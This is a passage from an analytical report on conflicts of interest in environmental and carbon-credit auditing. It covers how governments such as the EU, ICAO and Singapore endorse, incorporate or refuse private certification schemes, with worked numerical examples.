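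An auditor's reputation had some value in Gujarat because the regulator, which was outside the contract between plant and auditor, wanted accurate reports and could act on them. It inspected about 80 percent of the plants each year, and its head said it could tell good auditors from bad ones. Lenders are in a similar position when they read a company's accounts, since they may lose money if the figures are false.

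Carbon buyers have much less reason to care, since an inflated baseline gives them cheaper credits. Giles points out that registries and auditors also gain from more credits, so nobody in the deal wants an audit to find problems. The four firms that approved Kariba were all still working as auditors when she described the case. A developer with a strong project might pay for a strict auditor if buyers knew which auditors were strict and paid more for the projects they approved, but few buyers know enough to tell.

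Timber falls somewhere in between. A retailer also wants cheap certified wood, but once someone has exposed an auditor's bad record, the threat of protests gives the retailer a reason to avoid that auditor.

### What different remedies would change

The table applies several remedies to the auditor with a client worth 50,000 a year. It assumes that a back-check always exposes a lenient audit.

| Remedy | Expected loss from being strict | Chance of detection (%) | Penalty needed to deter leniency |
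|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 2 | 10,000,000 |
| Rotation: the client must change auditor after two years | 40,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Back-checks on a fifth of audits | 200,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Rotation and back-checks | 40,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| Random assignment at a fixed fee | 0 | 2 | None |

Rotation is probably less effective than it appears in the table. Verra already has a rotation rule, and four firms still approved the Kariba project. Each new auditor knows that other developers may hire it later, so a reputation for leniency stays valuable after any single contract ends.

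Random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please the client, but an auditor on a fixed fee still earns more by skipping samples, as Gujarat's underpaid auditors apparently did. The researchers therefore added back-checks and a bonus.

### Random assignment at scale

The Gujarat regulator's leadership approved the new system in 2012, but it also needed permission from the court that had created the audits, and got it only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant, and each plant pays a fixed fee. The regulator did not introduce on-site back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which funded the study, found that officials were still only reading the audit reports. A former official said the regulator had adopted the feasible proposals and left the rest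 for later. 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

The experiment's 28 percent cut in pollution came from the full package, so a scheme without back-checks may not achieve the same reduction. Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat model but made no changes. Neither state had a system of private auditors to reform, and plants there continued to certify their own compliance.

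India has since adopted random assignment in national law. Under the Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), auditors must not audit a project in which they have a financial interest, and the government can bar them permanently for falsifying data. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's prevails. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and they still list audits assigned by the company that runs the project among auditors' tasks, so companies may be able to choose their auditor in some cases. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

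### Verra's objections

In 2024 Renoster, a firm that rates carbon credits, proposed a similar system for Verra. Auditors would be chosen at random from a pool, paid from a global fund and given bonuses for finding overclaimed credits. Verra answered that random assignment would be "complicated" and that bringing in auditors from another region could double the cost of an audit, and it did not adopt the proposal.

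The cost matters most for small projects. If a doubled audit bill added $50,000 a year to the hypothetical forest project that issues 512,000 credits, each credit would cost about 10 cents more. With the correct baseline, the same project would issue 32,000 credits, and each would cost $1.56 more. Verra could reduce the cost by drawing only from auditors who already work in the region, though in some places that might leave very few firms.

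Verra also argues that firms pay for their own audits in almost every industry, and it asks who else would pay. Under the Gujarat model, a plant can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee. Verra's stronger argument is that carbon projects vary too much for one standard price. Most plants in the Gujarat study were textile plants, and auditors took the same kinds of samples at each. A carbon programme would probably need to set fees by project size and type.

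Having the standard-setter assign auditors also creates a conflict of interest, because Verra earns more when developers claim more credits. If its staff chose the auditors, they could favour lenient ones. A random draw would prevent this, as long as Verra, which controls who enters the pool, did not keep strict firms out.

Back-checks would work better for some parts of a carbon audit than for others. A second team can remeasure a rice field or count working stoves, and Verra's satellite review of the rice projects shows that such checks can find errors. But nobody can remeasure a baseline, because it is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. In a single audit, Giles counted more than 100 judgements that affected the number of credits. A second auditor might judge many of them differently without proving the first auditor wrong.

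### Sanctions and published results

Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) calls for auditors to be assigned independently and for professional sanctions against those who repeatedly approve overcredited projects. So far, the main sanction carbon auditors have faced is suspension by the standard-setter. Making auditors pay for excess credits would be a stronger deterrent, but few could pay anything like 10 million, so they would need insurance and would charge more. They could also defend themselves by showing that they had followed the approved methodology, so they would not be liable for the costliest errors.

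Transparency International U.S. also wants programmes to disclose failed verifications and repeated dealings between the same auditor and client. Outsiders could then see when a developer had replaced an auditor who refused to approve its credits. Verra's yearly scorecards for auditors could help too, though they are partly meant for developers, who may not want the strictest firm. If Verra's reviewers often rejected weak audits, developers would have more reason to hire an accurate auditor, as clean plants did in Gujarat.

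The Indian state of Maharashtra has tried publishing results for the polluters themselves. Since 2017 its regulator has rated large plants from one to five stars, based on government tests of their emissions, and put the ratings online. J-PAL reports that in a pilot, plants with a public rating were more likely to receive a formal notice from the regulator that could lead to legal action. A carbon buyer has no such powers. If it learns that a project has failed an audit, it can only refuse to buy the credits, and it may lose nothing by buying them anyway.

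## How governments take private standards into public law

Governments, unlike carbon buyers, can give private certificates legal effect, and some have. Meidinger (2000), in *Incorporation of "Private" Environmental Certification Systems in Formal Legal Systems*, found that certification schemes and legal systems share most of their parts, but that certification lacks a state command that every firm in an industry comply. Even so, company officials often said they had "no real choice" but to certify, for reasons ranging from customers' demands to fear of stricter regulation. A law that relies on a private certificate adds some of the missing compulsion.

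### Five degrees of legal effect

The table runs from the weakest form of support to the strongest.

| Mode | What the government does | Example | If the private scheme fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Recommends a private standard | British principles for carbon markets | The government withdraws its advice |
| Purchasing preference | Buys certified goods for its own use | Timber for British ministries | Ministries ask for another label |
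| Recognition as evidence | Writes its own legal test and accepts a certificate as proof | EU biofuel rules | Companies need another scheme or other proof |
| Eligibility list | Lets companies meet a duty, or part of it, with credits from named programmes | CORSIA, the UN aviation scheme; Singapore's carbon tax | Companies may run short of credits |
| Copying into statute | Turns private rules into law | US organic food rules | The government has to amend the law |

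Endorsing a private standard, unlike incorporating it into law, has no legal effect. In principles for voluntary carbon markets published in November 2024, the British government pointed companies to ICVCM's Core Carbon Principles as a mark of quality, but companies can still legally buy other credits.

Recognition and eligibility lists can look alike, but they give private bodies different roles. The EU's biofuel rules use recognition: the law defines a sustainable biofuel, and a certificate proves that a particular fuel qualifies. CORSIA, which requires airlines to hand over carbon credits, uses an eligibility list. Private programmes set the rules for the credits and issue them, while governments examine the programmes and mostly leave decisions about individual credits to them.

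When a government copies a private standard into law, it can take away the private body's freedom to set stricter rules. American organic certifiers had their own standards before Congress passed a national law in 1990 and the Department of Agriculture's detailed rules took effect in 2002. Private certifiers still inspect farms under the department's accreditation, but they may not require stricter practices as a condition of using their own mark. Meidinger had pointed out that officials can treat a rule as a maximum as well as a minimum, as the government explicitly did here.

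### Orchestration and delegation

Abbott and Snidal call it orchestration when states and international organisations steer private bodies they do not control, using tools such as money, technical help, endorsement and market access. Under delegation, by contrast, the authority belongs to the state.

One way to tell them apart is to ask what the private body could still do if the government withdrew. The auditors of Clean Development Mechanism projects could not have continued without accreditation from the mechanism's board, so their authority was delegated. If Austria had stopped its grants to the FSC in the 1990s, the FSC would have had less money but could still have certified forests.

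Abbott and Snidal call support like Austria's facilitative orchestration. In directive orchestration, a state attaches conditions to something the private body wants, such as a place on an official list. No government asked Verra to write its rules, and none can order it to rewrite a methodology. But a government can refuse credits issued under that methodology, which may have much the same result if enough of Verra's customers need the government's approval.

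### Timber for government offices

In 2000 the British government told its departments to look for timber from legal and sustainable sources. It later paid an advisory service, the Central Point of Expertise on Timber, to judge which labels proved this. Officials wrote the criteria, and the service compared each scheme's rules with them. The FSC and Canada's national forest standard passed the first assessment, in 2004. PEFC and the American SFI had shown only that their timber was legal. Both changed their rules and passed the following year.

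This is stronger evidence of upward pressure than most research on rivalry between forest labels provides, because the weaker schemes had a published target and a large customer that insisted on it. The pressure stopped once they met the target. A ministry then had no reason to prefer the FSC to PEFC, whatever differences environmental groups saw between them.

From 2009, central departments had to buy timber that was legal and sustainable, or that carried an export licence under an agreement between the EU and the producing country. The policy did not bind local councils. Suppliers without a certificate could offer other documents as evidence. A department that discovered false paperwork could end its contract with the supplier, but only the auditor or the label's owner could cancel the certificate.

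EU law limits how far a public buyer can favour one label. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands after a Dutch province had named two labels, one organic and one fair trade, in a tender for coffee machines and supplies. The province could have used the criteria behind the labels, but could not demand the labels themselves. A 2014 directive relaxed this rule, so a public buyer may now require a label if its criteria relate to the goods and were set through an open process by a body the bidder does not control. The buyer must still accept equivalent labels. A buyer that considers PEFC too lenient therefore needs criteria that PEFC fails, since naming the FSC alone would not be enough to exclude it.

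### Biofuels and the Court of Auditors

The EU gave certificates more legal weight in its Renewable Energy Directive of 2009. A biofuel counted towards national energy targets, and qualified for subsidy, only if it met environmental criteria. It had to produce at least 35 percent less greenhouse gas than fossil fuel, a threshold that later rose. The crop could not come from land that was primary forest, wetland or certain other types in January 2008.

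The EU's 2009 Renewable Energy Directive let the European Commission recognise private biofuel certification schemes for up to five years at a time, because European officials could not inspect every cane field in Brazil. If a supplier held a certificate from a recognised scheme, national authorities could not demand further evidence on the points the recognition covered. The Commission recognised the first seven schemes in July 2011, including a version of Bonsucro's sugar cane standard written for the EU.

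Sugar cane easily passed the greenhouse gas test. The directive assigned cane ethanol a standard figure of 24 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, compared with 83.8 for fossil fuel, a saving of 71 percent. Cane growers mainly had to prove the history of their land, and that proof depended on the private auditor.

In a 2016 special report, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and administration, found that the Commission had recognised schemes without requiring them to look for land disputes, forced or child labour, or dangerous working conditions. Some schemes could not adequately verify that fuel sold as recycled waste, such as used cooking oil, really came from waste. A few companies dominated the governing bodies of some schemes, which created a risk of conflicts of interest.

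The auditors' most serious finding was that the Commission did not check whether recognised schemes applied the rules they had submitted, and had no system for receiving complaints. The EU had never asked Bonsucro to check for land disputes, so EU recognition of the scheme did not help the Cambodian villagers who accused a company linked to Mitr Phol of evicting them.

The EU has since tightened the system. A 2015 amendment required schemes to send the Commission annual reports. A 2018 directive required national authorities to supervise the auditing firms, and a 2022 regulation set common rules for audits, auditors' qualifications, complaints and the withdrawal of certificates. Private schemes now have less freedom to decide what an audit involves. But companies still hire their own auditors, and the 2018 directive did not add land rights or working conditions to the legal criteria.

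### CORSIA and its list of programmes

International flights fall largely outside national climate targets. In 2016 the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines must offset the sector's emissions above a baseline. Each airline's share is its emissions multiplied by a growth factor for the whole sector. If an airline emits 10 million tonnes on covered routes and the factor is 15 percent, it must cancel 1.5 million carbon credits.

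By July 2026, 126 states were taking part, according to AIN (2026). Participation is voluntary until the end of the year and becomes mandatory in 2027, with exemptions for some small and poor states.

ICAO leaves the issuing of credits to crediting programmes. Its Council, made up of 36 states, decides which programmes are eligible, on the advice of the Technical Advisory Body. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units*, the body assesses each programme as a whole against criteria that the Council adopted in March 2019. The Council can also exclude specific types of credit. For 2027 to 2029 it refused several of Verra's methods, including ones for retiring coal plants early and some for cookstoves and carbon capture, according to ESG Post's *ICAO reaffirms verified carbon standard eligibility for CORSIA phase two*. Verra reported that the Council had also reversed some of its earlier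 exclusions.

The ICAO Council approves programmes for one compliance period at a time. On 31 October 2025 it approved four for the 2027 to 2029 period: the American Carbon Registry, Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), Gold Standard and Verra's Verified Carbon Standard (ICAO, *Summary of Decisions*, 2025). By June 2026, ten programmes were eligible for the 2024 to 2026 period (ICAO, *CORSIA Newsletter*, 2026).

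In early 2026, another 25 organisations applied for the 2027 to 2029 period. They included a Zimbabwean state body and a Russian national scheme, so governments are now applying to join a list that relies mostly on private programmes. The advisory body also began to assess the UN's new crediting mechanism under the Paris Agreement. According to ICAO, the Council accepted the advisory body's latest recommendations and updated the list in November 2026.

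Programmes can lose eligibility when a period ends. ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units Informal Summary Table* (2026) lists the Clean Development Mechanism and China's national programme as eligible only for 2021 to 2023. The Council did not have to expel them mid-period, which would have left airlines holding credits they could no longer use. Programmes must also report material changes to their rules, as Verra and Gold Standard each did twice in 2026, and anyone can file a form reporting that a programme has departed from its terms.

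When the ICAO Council adopted the criteria, the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, warned that they could be worthless without full transparency and detailed rules. In *ICAO Moves Forward on CORSIA, But Must Step up Its Game*, it asked for rules that would admit only reductions from genuinely additional effort. ICAO now publishes the advisory body's recommendations and the applications, except for commercially confidential parts.

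Outsiders can therefore see where the Council has been lenient. In early 2026, a World Bank forest programme, the BioCarbon Fund Initiative for Sustainable Forest Landscapes, joined the list for 2024 to 2026. In ICAO's *TAB Recommendations* (2026), the advisory body asked the programme to show that its baselines were conservative and below the emissions expected without action, but gave it until its application for 2027 to 2029 to do so. The postponed requirement was important because inflated baselines caused much of the overcrediting in forest projects.

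### Letters of authorisation and Article 6 labels

An airline can use a credit from an approved programme only if the government of the country where the project operates also authorises its use abroad. Governments do this under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which covers trade in emission cuts between countries.

Letters of authorisation are meant to prevent double counting. Suppose a country would have emitted 100 million tonnes, but a cookstove project reduces this to 95 million. If an airline uses the project's 5 million credits and the country reports 95 million tonnes towards its own target, both have claimed the same cut. In the letter, the host government promises a corresponding adjustment, meaning it will add the 5 million tonnes back and report 100 million.

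Verra (2026) said in January that its registry was ready to label credits that had host-country authorisation or met CORSIA's requirements. An Article 6 label shows that the host government has authorised the credit, but not whether the project cut emissions by a full tonne, so a credit with an inflated baseline can carry it. A letter of authorisation would not have corrected the overcrediting that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found in cookstove projects.

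Host governments have issued few letters. For most of 2025, only one project, run by Guyana's forestry commission under ART, supplied airlines, with about 15.8 million credits, according to Argus' *Viewpoint* (2025). Developers also had to show that the host country had made the adjustment in its report to the UN, or buy insurance in case the country broke its promise. Boeing, the carbon market firm Abatable and the investment company GenZero counted 36.6 million credits ready for use, about a tenth of the volume still waiting for host governments, according to OPIS's *Global Eligible Corsia Supply Takes Only a 10th of Pipeline*.

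By August 2026, letters covered 72 million credits, up from 40 million at the start of the year (Thome 2026, *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply*). IATA, the airlines' trade association, expected airlines to need between 169.5 and 214.8 million credits for 2024 to 2026 (Thome 2026, *CORSIA*). The letters therefore covered 34 to 42 percent of the expected need, with a deadline in January 2028.

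A shortage of credits puts pressure on governments to accept weaker ones, much as a shortage of certified wood led the FSC to allow uncertified fibre in 1997. The European Commission had proposed extra quality criteria for the credits that EU airlines use under CORSIA (Lydka Morris, April 2026). By July it was proposing to drop them for the first phase (Yadav, 2026, *EU proposes removing additional CORSIA credit quality criteria for Phase 1*).

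Scarcity also makes official approval valuable. In December 2025 Argus put the price of credits usable in CORSIA's first phase at $20.90, compared with $3.15 for ordinary African cookstove credits. The Core Carbon label, which no law required airlines to buy, had added little to the price of landfill gas credits, although one stove developer had agreed to sell labelled credits at $15 to $20. Part of CORSIA's premium pays for a host government's signature, so the price does not measure how much carbon a project saved.

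### Carbon taxes that accept credits

Singapore charges large industrial emitters a carbon tax, which rose to S$45 a tonne in 2026. Since 2024, companies have been able to offset up to 5 percent of their taxable emissions with international credits. A facility that emits a million tonnes can use 50,000 credits. If each costs S$30, the company pays S$1.5 million for credits instead of S$2.25 million in tax, saving S$750,000.

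Singapore's government accepts only carbon credits that are additional, permanent and counted only once, among other conditions. It signs an agreement with the host country, then publishes a list of the crediting programmes and methods it accepts from that country. Papua New Guinea was the first partner, in 2023. The host government must also authorise the credits. Singapore can remove a method from the list without ending its arrangements with the programme or the country, which makes withdrawal easier than under an all-or-nothing approval.

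The 5 percent limit also caps the damage from bad credits. If only a quarter of the facility's 50,000 credits represented real cuts, emissions would fall by only 12,500 tonnes. The treasury would still lose S$2.25 million, or S$180 for each real tonne, four times the tax rate. Inflated credits accepted against a tax therefore cost the public money as well as misleading the buyer's customers, which is their main harm in the voluntary market.

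Colombia's carbon tax, introduced in 2017, at first let companies cover their whole bill with carbon credits from Colombian projects. In 2021 Carbon Market Watch reported that two forest projects had used baselines well above the government's estimates, and that companies had used the resulting credits to avoid the tax. A 2022 tax reform limited credits to half of the bill. South Africa's carbon tax began in 2019 and limited credits to 5 or 10 percent, depending on the industry. It accepted credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, Verra and Gold Standard for projects within the country.

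Singapore has also helped to write rules for other governments. In November 2025 its climate secretariat, Gold Standard and Verra published a protocol for countries that want to use private crediting programmes towards their national targets under Article 6. Gold Standard and Verra know how registries and audits work in practice, and a ministry starting from nothing would need that knowledge. But they earn fees on the credits that would pass through the system. In its talks with governments, Verra seeks acceptance of its programme, "ideally explicit recognition".

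### What governments gain and what they give up

The clearest benefit of using private standards is speed. ICAO adopted its criteria in March 2019 and had published the fourth edition of its list of approved programmes by November 2020. The UN's own crediting mechanism, which governments agreed to create under the Paris Agreement in 2015, had barely begun to approve methodologies a decade later. ICAO could move faster because the private programmes already had registries, auditors and methodologies. Those methodologies also led to the overcrediting that researchers later found, so ICAO saved time partly by accepting errors that it would have to find and exclude afterwards.

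Private auditors can also inspect sites that officials can't. A European inspector has no right to enter a Brazilian plantation, but a grower who wants a certificate agrees by contract to let an auditor in. For a government with few inspectors, these audits may be the only source of evidence about conditions abroad.

Coglianese points out that voluntary standards do not require the monitoring and enforcement capacity that binding law does. A government that writes such standards into law needs some of that capacity to oversee the schemes. The European Commission recognised its first biofuel schemes without building that capacity, and national authorities had to accept certificates from schemes that nobody in government was checking. The lack of oversight damaged more than the EU's targets, since a farmer harmed by a certified company could complain to the scheme but had no obvious public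 office to turn to.

Public access is a smaller problem for the sustainability schemes than for technical standards. The FSC and Verra publish their rules for free, whereas ISO and many engineering bodies sell theirs. When a law refers to one of these paid standards, citizens may have to pay to read what the law requires. In 2023 an American appeals court allowed a non-profit group to post such standards online. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified releasing a set of safety standards that formed part of EU law. Free access can reduce the income of standards bodies that depend on sales, which may make them rely more on industry for money.

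Lock-in depends partly on how the law refers to the standard. American federal regulations that refer to a private standard cover only the edition the agency approved. If the private body corrects a mistake, the old version stays in force until the agency acts. A law that always adopted the latest edition would avoid this delay, but the private body could then change people's legal duties without government approval. ICAO's arrangement lies between the two, since programmes can revise their rules but must report material changes, which the advisory body then reviews.

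Expelling a scheme becomes harder as more companies depend on it. If ICAO had removed ART in mid-2025, airlines would have had no usable credits, because the Guyana project was the only source. Removing Verra would hurt airlines that had already bought its credits, developers waiting for host-country letters and governments that had issued them. All of them would have reason to lobby against the decision, even if Verra had broken the terms of its approval. Short approval periods and exclusions for single methods reduce this problem, because a government can let an approval lapse or drop one kind of credit and leave the rest in use. Competing programmes would also help if the smaller ones could supply enough credits to replace the one removed.

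## How governments refuse or restrict private certification

Letting an approval lapse, as ICAO can, is a mild way to restrain a private scheme. A government can also refuse to accept a certificate as proof that a company obeyed the law, restrict what companies may advertise based on a certificate or credit, or bar certified goods or credits from a market. The European Union has done all three since 2011. Exposed weaknesses in certification strongly influenced its rules on deforestation and advertising. Low carbon prices probably did more than such weaknesses to end its use of UN carbon credits, and it is now bringing credits back because of the cost of meeting a new climate target.

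### Deforestation checks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), known as the deforestation regulation, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya, wood and many products made from them. A company may put these goods on the EU market only if they come from land not deforested after 31 December 2020 and were produced in line with the laws of the country of origin. The company must also file a statement that it has checked both points.

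An importer first collects the coordinates of every plot that supplied the goods, along with evidence that production was legal. It then assesses the risk that the goods break the rules, weighing 14 factors. Certificates fall under the last factor, and they count only if the information behind them meets the regulation's standard of evidence. If the risk is more than negligible, the importer must reduce it before selling the goods, for example by commissioning an audit. An importer that relies on a certificate alone is still liable if its own checks fall short.

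The EU gives private certification less weight in its deforestation regulation than in its biofuels rules. The regulation mentions the private schemes recognised for biofuels but treats their certificates as supplementary information. A palm oil certificate can therefore establish that a fuel counts towards energy targets, but it can only support the case that the oil is deforestation-free.

The regulation does accept one document as full proof of legality, a government-issued license under an EU system called FLEGT. A timber-exporting country can issue these licenses for its shipments if it has an agreement with the EU. The importer must still show that licensed timber meets the rules on deforestation.

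### Why certified goods get no green lane

The European Commission's *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation-free products* (2026) rules out a "green lane" for certified goods. The Commission warns that schemes vary in how much they publish and how they enforce their rules, that some private ones lack independent audits, and that chain-of-custody records are vulnerable to fraud. It also tells importers to look for conflicts of interest in how a scheme is run.

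Some certification schemes also have different requirements from the law. Suppose a sawmill buys equal volumes of logs from nine certified forests and one forest it cannot trace. Under the accounting method that some schemes allow, it can mix the logs and sell 90 percent of its planks as certified. Under the deforestation regulation, it cannot sell any of the mixed batch in the EU, because any plank might come from the untraced forest.

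Certifiers and the regulation also differ on timing. If an auditor finds that a certified plantation cleared forest in 2022, the scheme may leave the certificate valid while the owner makes amends, but the regulation disqualifies everything grown on that plot. The EUDR Community of Practice's *Ad-hoc Meeting with Certification Systems* (2026), a summary of a July meeting between schemes and people working on the regulation, notes a similar difference on legality: some schemes record a violation only once someone has conclusively established it, whereas an importer has to show that the risk is negligible.

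Campaigners had pressed for this outcome. Greenpeace's *EU policies should not rely on certification schemes* (2021), a letter to two European commissioners, drew on the group's own review of certification. Campaigners had reason to worry, because a study by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) had included mandatory certification among four possible policies. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal in 2021, Sam Lawson, director of Earthsight, warned that the law looked likely to depend on flawed certificates even without a formal green lane.

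Criticism of certification only partly explains the decision. The EU's earlier timber rules did not treat certificates as full proof either. Their article on risk assessment and mitigation let importers take a scheme into account only if it met set criteria, such as third-party checks at least every 12 months. The EU's evaluation later found that its timber laws had failed to curb illegal logging, so public enforcement had a poor record too.

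Better monitoring technology also made it easier for governments to refuse certificates as proof. An official in Europe can now use coordinates and satellite images to check whether a plot lost its forest, which once required a visit. Satellites cannot show whether a farmer had the right to use the land, and participants at the July meeting said companies struggle most to obtain and verify evidence of legality. Certificates therefore remain most useful for showing legality, which public authorities find hardest to check themselves.

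### The certifiers' objection

Certification schemes complain mainly about duplicated work. A paper published by Evidensia argues that schemes already verify much of the required information, including evidence of legality, before goods reach the EU. At the July meeting, schemes asked whether importers still need the underlying documents when an audit report confirms legality. They also reported that buyers use different satellite providers and risk thresholds, so one buyer may accept a plot that another rejects.

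The complaint is reasonable where an audit was sound, but importers have also relied on certificates instead of checking. In trial inspections, the Dutch enforcement agency, the NVWA, found companies whose only evidence of legality was a certificate. Others knew where their suppliers' plots were but could not show that a particular shipment came from those plots. In *Implementing the EU Deforestation Regulation*, written for the environmental group ECOS, Porteron and Forbicini (2026) reviewed the public documents of ten schemes, including the FSC, PEFC and the RSPO. They found large differences in traceability and risk assessment, and recommended assigning auditors at random to reduce conflicts of interest.

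The NVWA has proposed a compromise in which its inspectors may skip a check, such as the one on land rights, and spend their time elsewhere if the agency trusts a certification scheme on that point. The agency is assessing each scheme's independence, transparency and treatment of violators, and then which parts of the regulation the scheme reliably covers. It would review its trust in a scheme at least every year, and certified companies would remain subject to inspection.

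Authorities have reason to want such help because their staff is limited. Each year, a member state must check at least 3 percent of the companies that trade in goods from standard-risk countries, 9 percent for high-risk countries and 1 percent for low-risk ones. A state with 2,000 companies buying from standard-risk countries would have to inspect only 60. The other 1,940 could go unchecked that year, and many may rely on their certificates more than the law allows.

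### Two postponements

The deforestation regulation entered into force in June 2023, but the EU has twice postponed the date by which companies must comply. The first delay, agreed in 2024, moved it to December 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) then moved it to 30 December 2026 and reduced some companies' duties, citing trade partners' complaints about the rules' complexity, among other reasons. Micro and small enterprises have until 30 June 2027, except for timber products that the older rules already covered, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*.

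As of early December 2026, the EUDR's main duties still do not apply to anyone. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *The EUDR is on the horizon*, reported strong opposition from the United States and considered a third delay possible but less likely than implementation. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave 30 December as the start date.

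Trade politics has changed the regulation's timetable and paperwork, but not its rule on certificates. Porteron and Forbicini report that in May 2026 the Commission proposed removing leather from the covered products without changing the role of certification. Unlike Austria's 1992 timber label, the regulation also covers goods produced in Europe, which makes it harder to attack as discriminatory.

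### Climate-neutral products and unverified labels

Directive (EU) 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, has applied since 27 September 2026 and adds several practices to the EU's list of unfair ones. A company may no longer claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate if the claim relies on offsetting emissions.

An airline that uses carbon credits to advertise a "CO2-neutral flight" breaks the ban even if every credit represents a full tonne of CO2 avoided or removed, because the flight itself still emits. The airline may say that it paid for a forest project, provided it does not mislead customers about what the payment achieved. The directive's preamble would allow a neutrality claim based on the product's own life-cycle emissions.

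The Commission's original 2022 proposal did not include the ban on offset claims. The European Parliament added it to its negotiating position in May 2023, four months after the press investigation into forest credits. The timing suggests that the scandal helped bring about the ban, although the legal argument for it concerns what customers understand, not how many tonnes of emissions a project saved.

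Companies can still retire and report credits, but they can no longer use them to sell a product as climate-neutral. This gives crediting programmes another reason to seek customers such as airlines under CORSIA.

The directive treats labels more gently. A company may display a sustainability label only if a public authority created it or a certification scheme stands behind it. Vedder Price's *Requirements for certification schemes* (2026), a law firm's guidance note, sets out four requirements for such a scheme:

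- It must be open to companies on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms.
- Its owner must consult relevant experts and stakeholders.
- It must have procedures for dealing with non-compliance.
- A third party must monitor compliance.

These conditions remove labels that companies award to themselves, which helps established schemes such as the FSC by eliminating cheap competitors. Because the conditions concern a scheme's procedures and not its results, a forest label with no measurable effect on deforestation can meet all four. A label whose auditors are chosen and paid by the firms they inspect can probably meet them too, as long as the auditors meet recognised standards of independence.

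The Commission's proposed Green Claims Directive, published in March 2023, would have gone further by requiring companies to back specific environmental claims with evidence and have an accredited verifier approve them before publication. In June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that the text under negotiation would burden very small firms. Italy dropped its support, and the negotiators cancelled their final meeting. The talks broke off because of the cost to business and a political turn against regulation, rather than any evidence that unverified claims were harmless.

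Without that law, national consumer authorities and courts will mostly judge specific claims after companies have made them. The failed proposal would also have created a new market for private verifiers, raising the same questions as carbon auditing about who chooses and pays them.

### Industrial gases

The EU has gone furthest with carbon credits, which it first accepted in its emissions market, then partly barred, and finally excluded. Companies in that market must surrender one allowance for each tonne they emit. For some years they could instead surrender a limited number of UN credits, mostly from the Clean Development Mechanism.

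Many of the early credits came from factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22. The process also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that costs little to burn and that the mechanism counted as 11,700 times as warming as CO2. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 could in principle earn 3.51 million credits a year by burning the waste. At an invented price of €10 each, the credits would bring in €35.1 million, compared with €15 million from the refrigerant if it sold for €1,500 a tonne.

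A factory that earns carbon credits for destroying a waste gas has a reason to produce more of it. The UN's rules limited how much waste gas could earn credits, but in 2010 campaigners, including the group now called Carbon Market Watch, presented evidence that some factories had produced more HFC-23 when they could earn credits for it. In June 2011 the EU adopted a ban, starting in 2013, on credits from HFC-23 projects and from projects that cut nitrous oxide at adipic acid plants. Companies could still use existing credits for their 2012 emissions, so they had almost two years' notice.

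The EU's exclusion of HFC-23 credits is the clearest example of a government acting on a credibility failure, but overcrediting was only part of its objection. HFC-23 projects later scored best in Probst and colleagues' review of carbon credits. The EU also objected that the credits paid factories far more than the clean-up cost and could undermine the Montreal Protocol, under which governments were phasing out HCFC-22. Most of the money went to a few factories, largely in China and India, while the EU wanted more projects in the poorest countries. From 2013 it accepted credits from newly registered projects only if they were in least developed countries.

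### The end of UN credits after 2020

The price of an EU allowance fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to below €5 in 2013, after the recession cut industrial emissions. UN credits fell below €1. By 2013 the market had a surplus of about two billion allowances, which was holding the price down. Roughly half of it came from the just over a billion UN credits that companies had used for 2008 to 2012.

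In October 2014, EU leaders agreed to cut domestic emissions by at least 40 percent by 2030, which left no place for international credits after 2020. The decision excluded good credits as well as bad ones, so doubts about quality cannot fully explain it. Low prices probably mattered more, because additional credits at less than €1 would have weakened the incentive to cut emissions in Europe. The Kyoto Protocol's second period would also end in 2020, and governments had not yet agreed on rules for a successor market.

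| Period | Credits the EU emissions market accepts | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | Most UN credits, up to a limit | Companies, in place of allowances |
| 2013–2020 | UN credits, except those from HFC-23 and adipic acid projects; new projects only from least developed countries | Companies, in place of allowances |
| 2021–2035 | None | Nobody, though the EU may consider a pilot from 2031 |
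| 2036–2040 | High-quality credits under the Paris Agreement, as proposed in July 2026 | An EU purchasing facility |

The mechanism was a public programme, and the EU still found that it could not rely on all of the mechanism's credits, so private certification was not the main failure here.

### How credits returned to EU climate policy

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026), adopted in March, sets a target of cutting net emissions by 90 percent from 1990 levels by 2040. It provides for international credits to contribute up to 5 percent of 1990 emissions from 2036, which would reduce the cut required within the EU to 85 percent. Climate & Company's *International (Article 6) Credits under the EU 2040 Climate Target* (2025) puts that 5 percent at 232 million tonnes in 2040.

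The adopted text requires the Commission to include credits in later proposals, but does not itself allow any company or government to use them. It leaves their origin, quality and conditions of use to further EU law, which must ensure additionality, permanence, sound monitoring, protection of human rights and no double counting. The Commission must also consider adding criteria to those of the Paris Agreement's new UN mechanism, particularly on permanence and human rights, so approval by a public UN body may not be enough.

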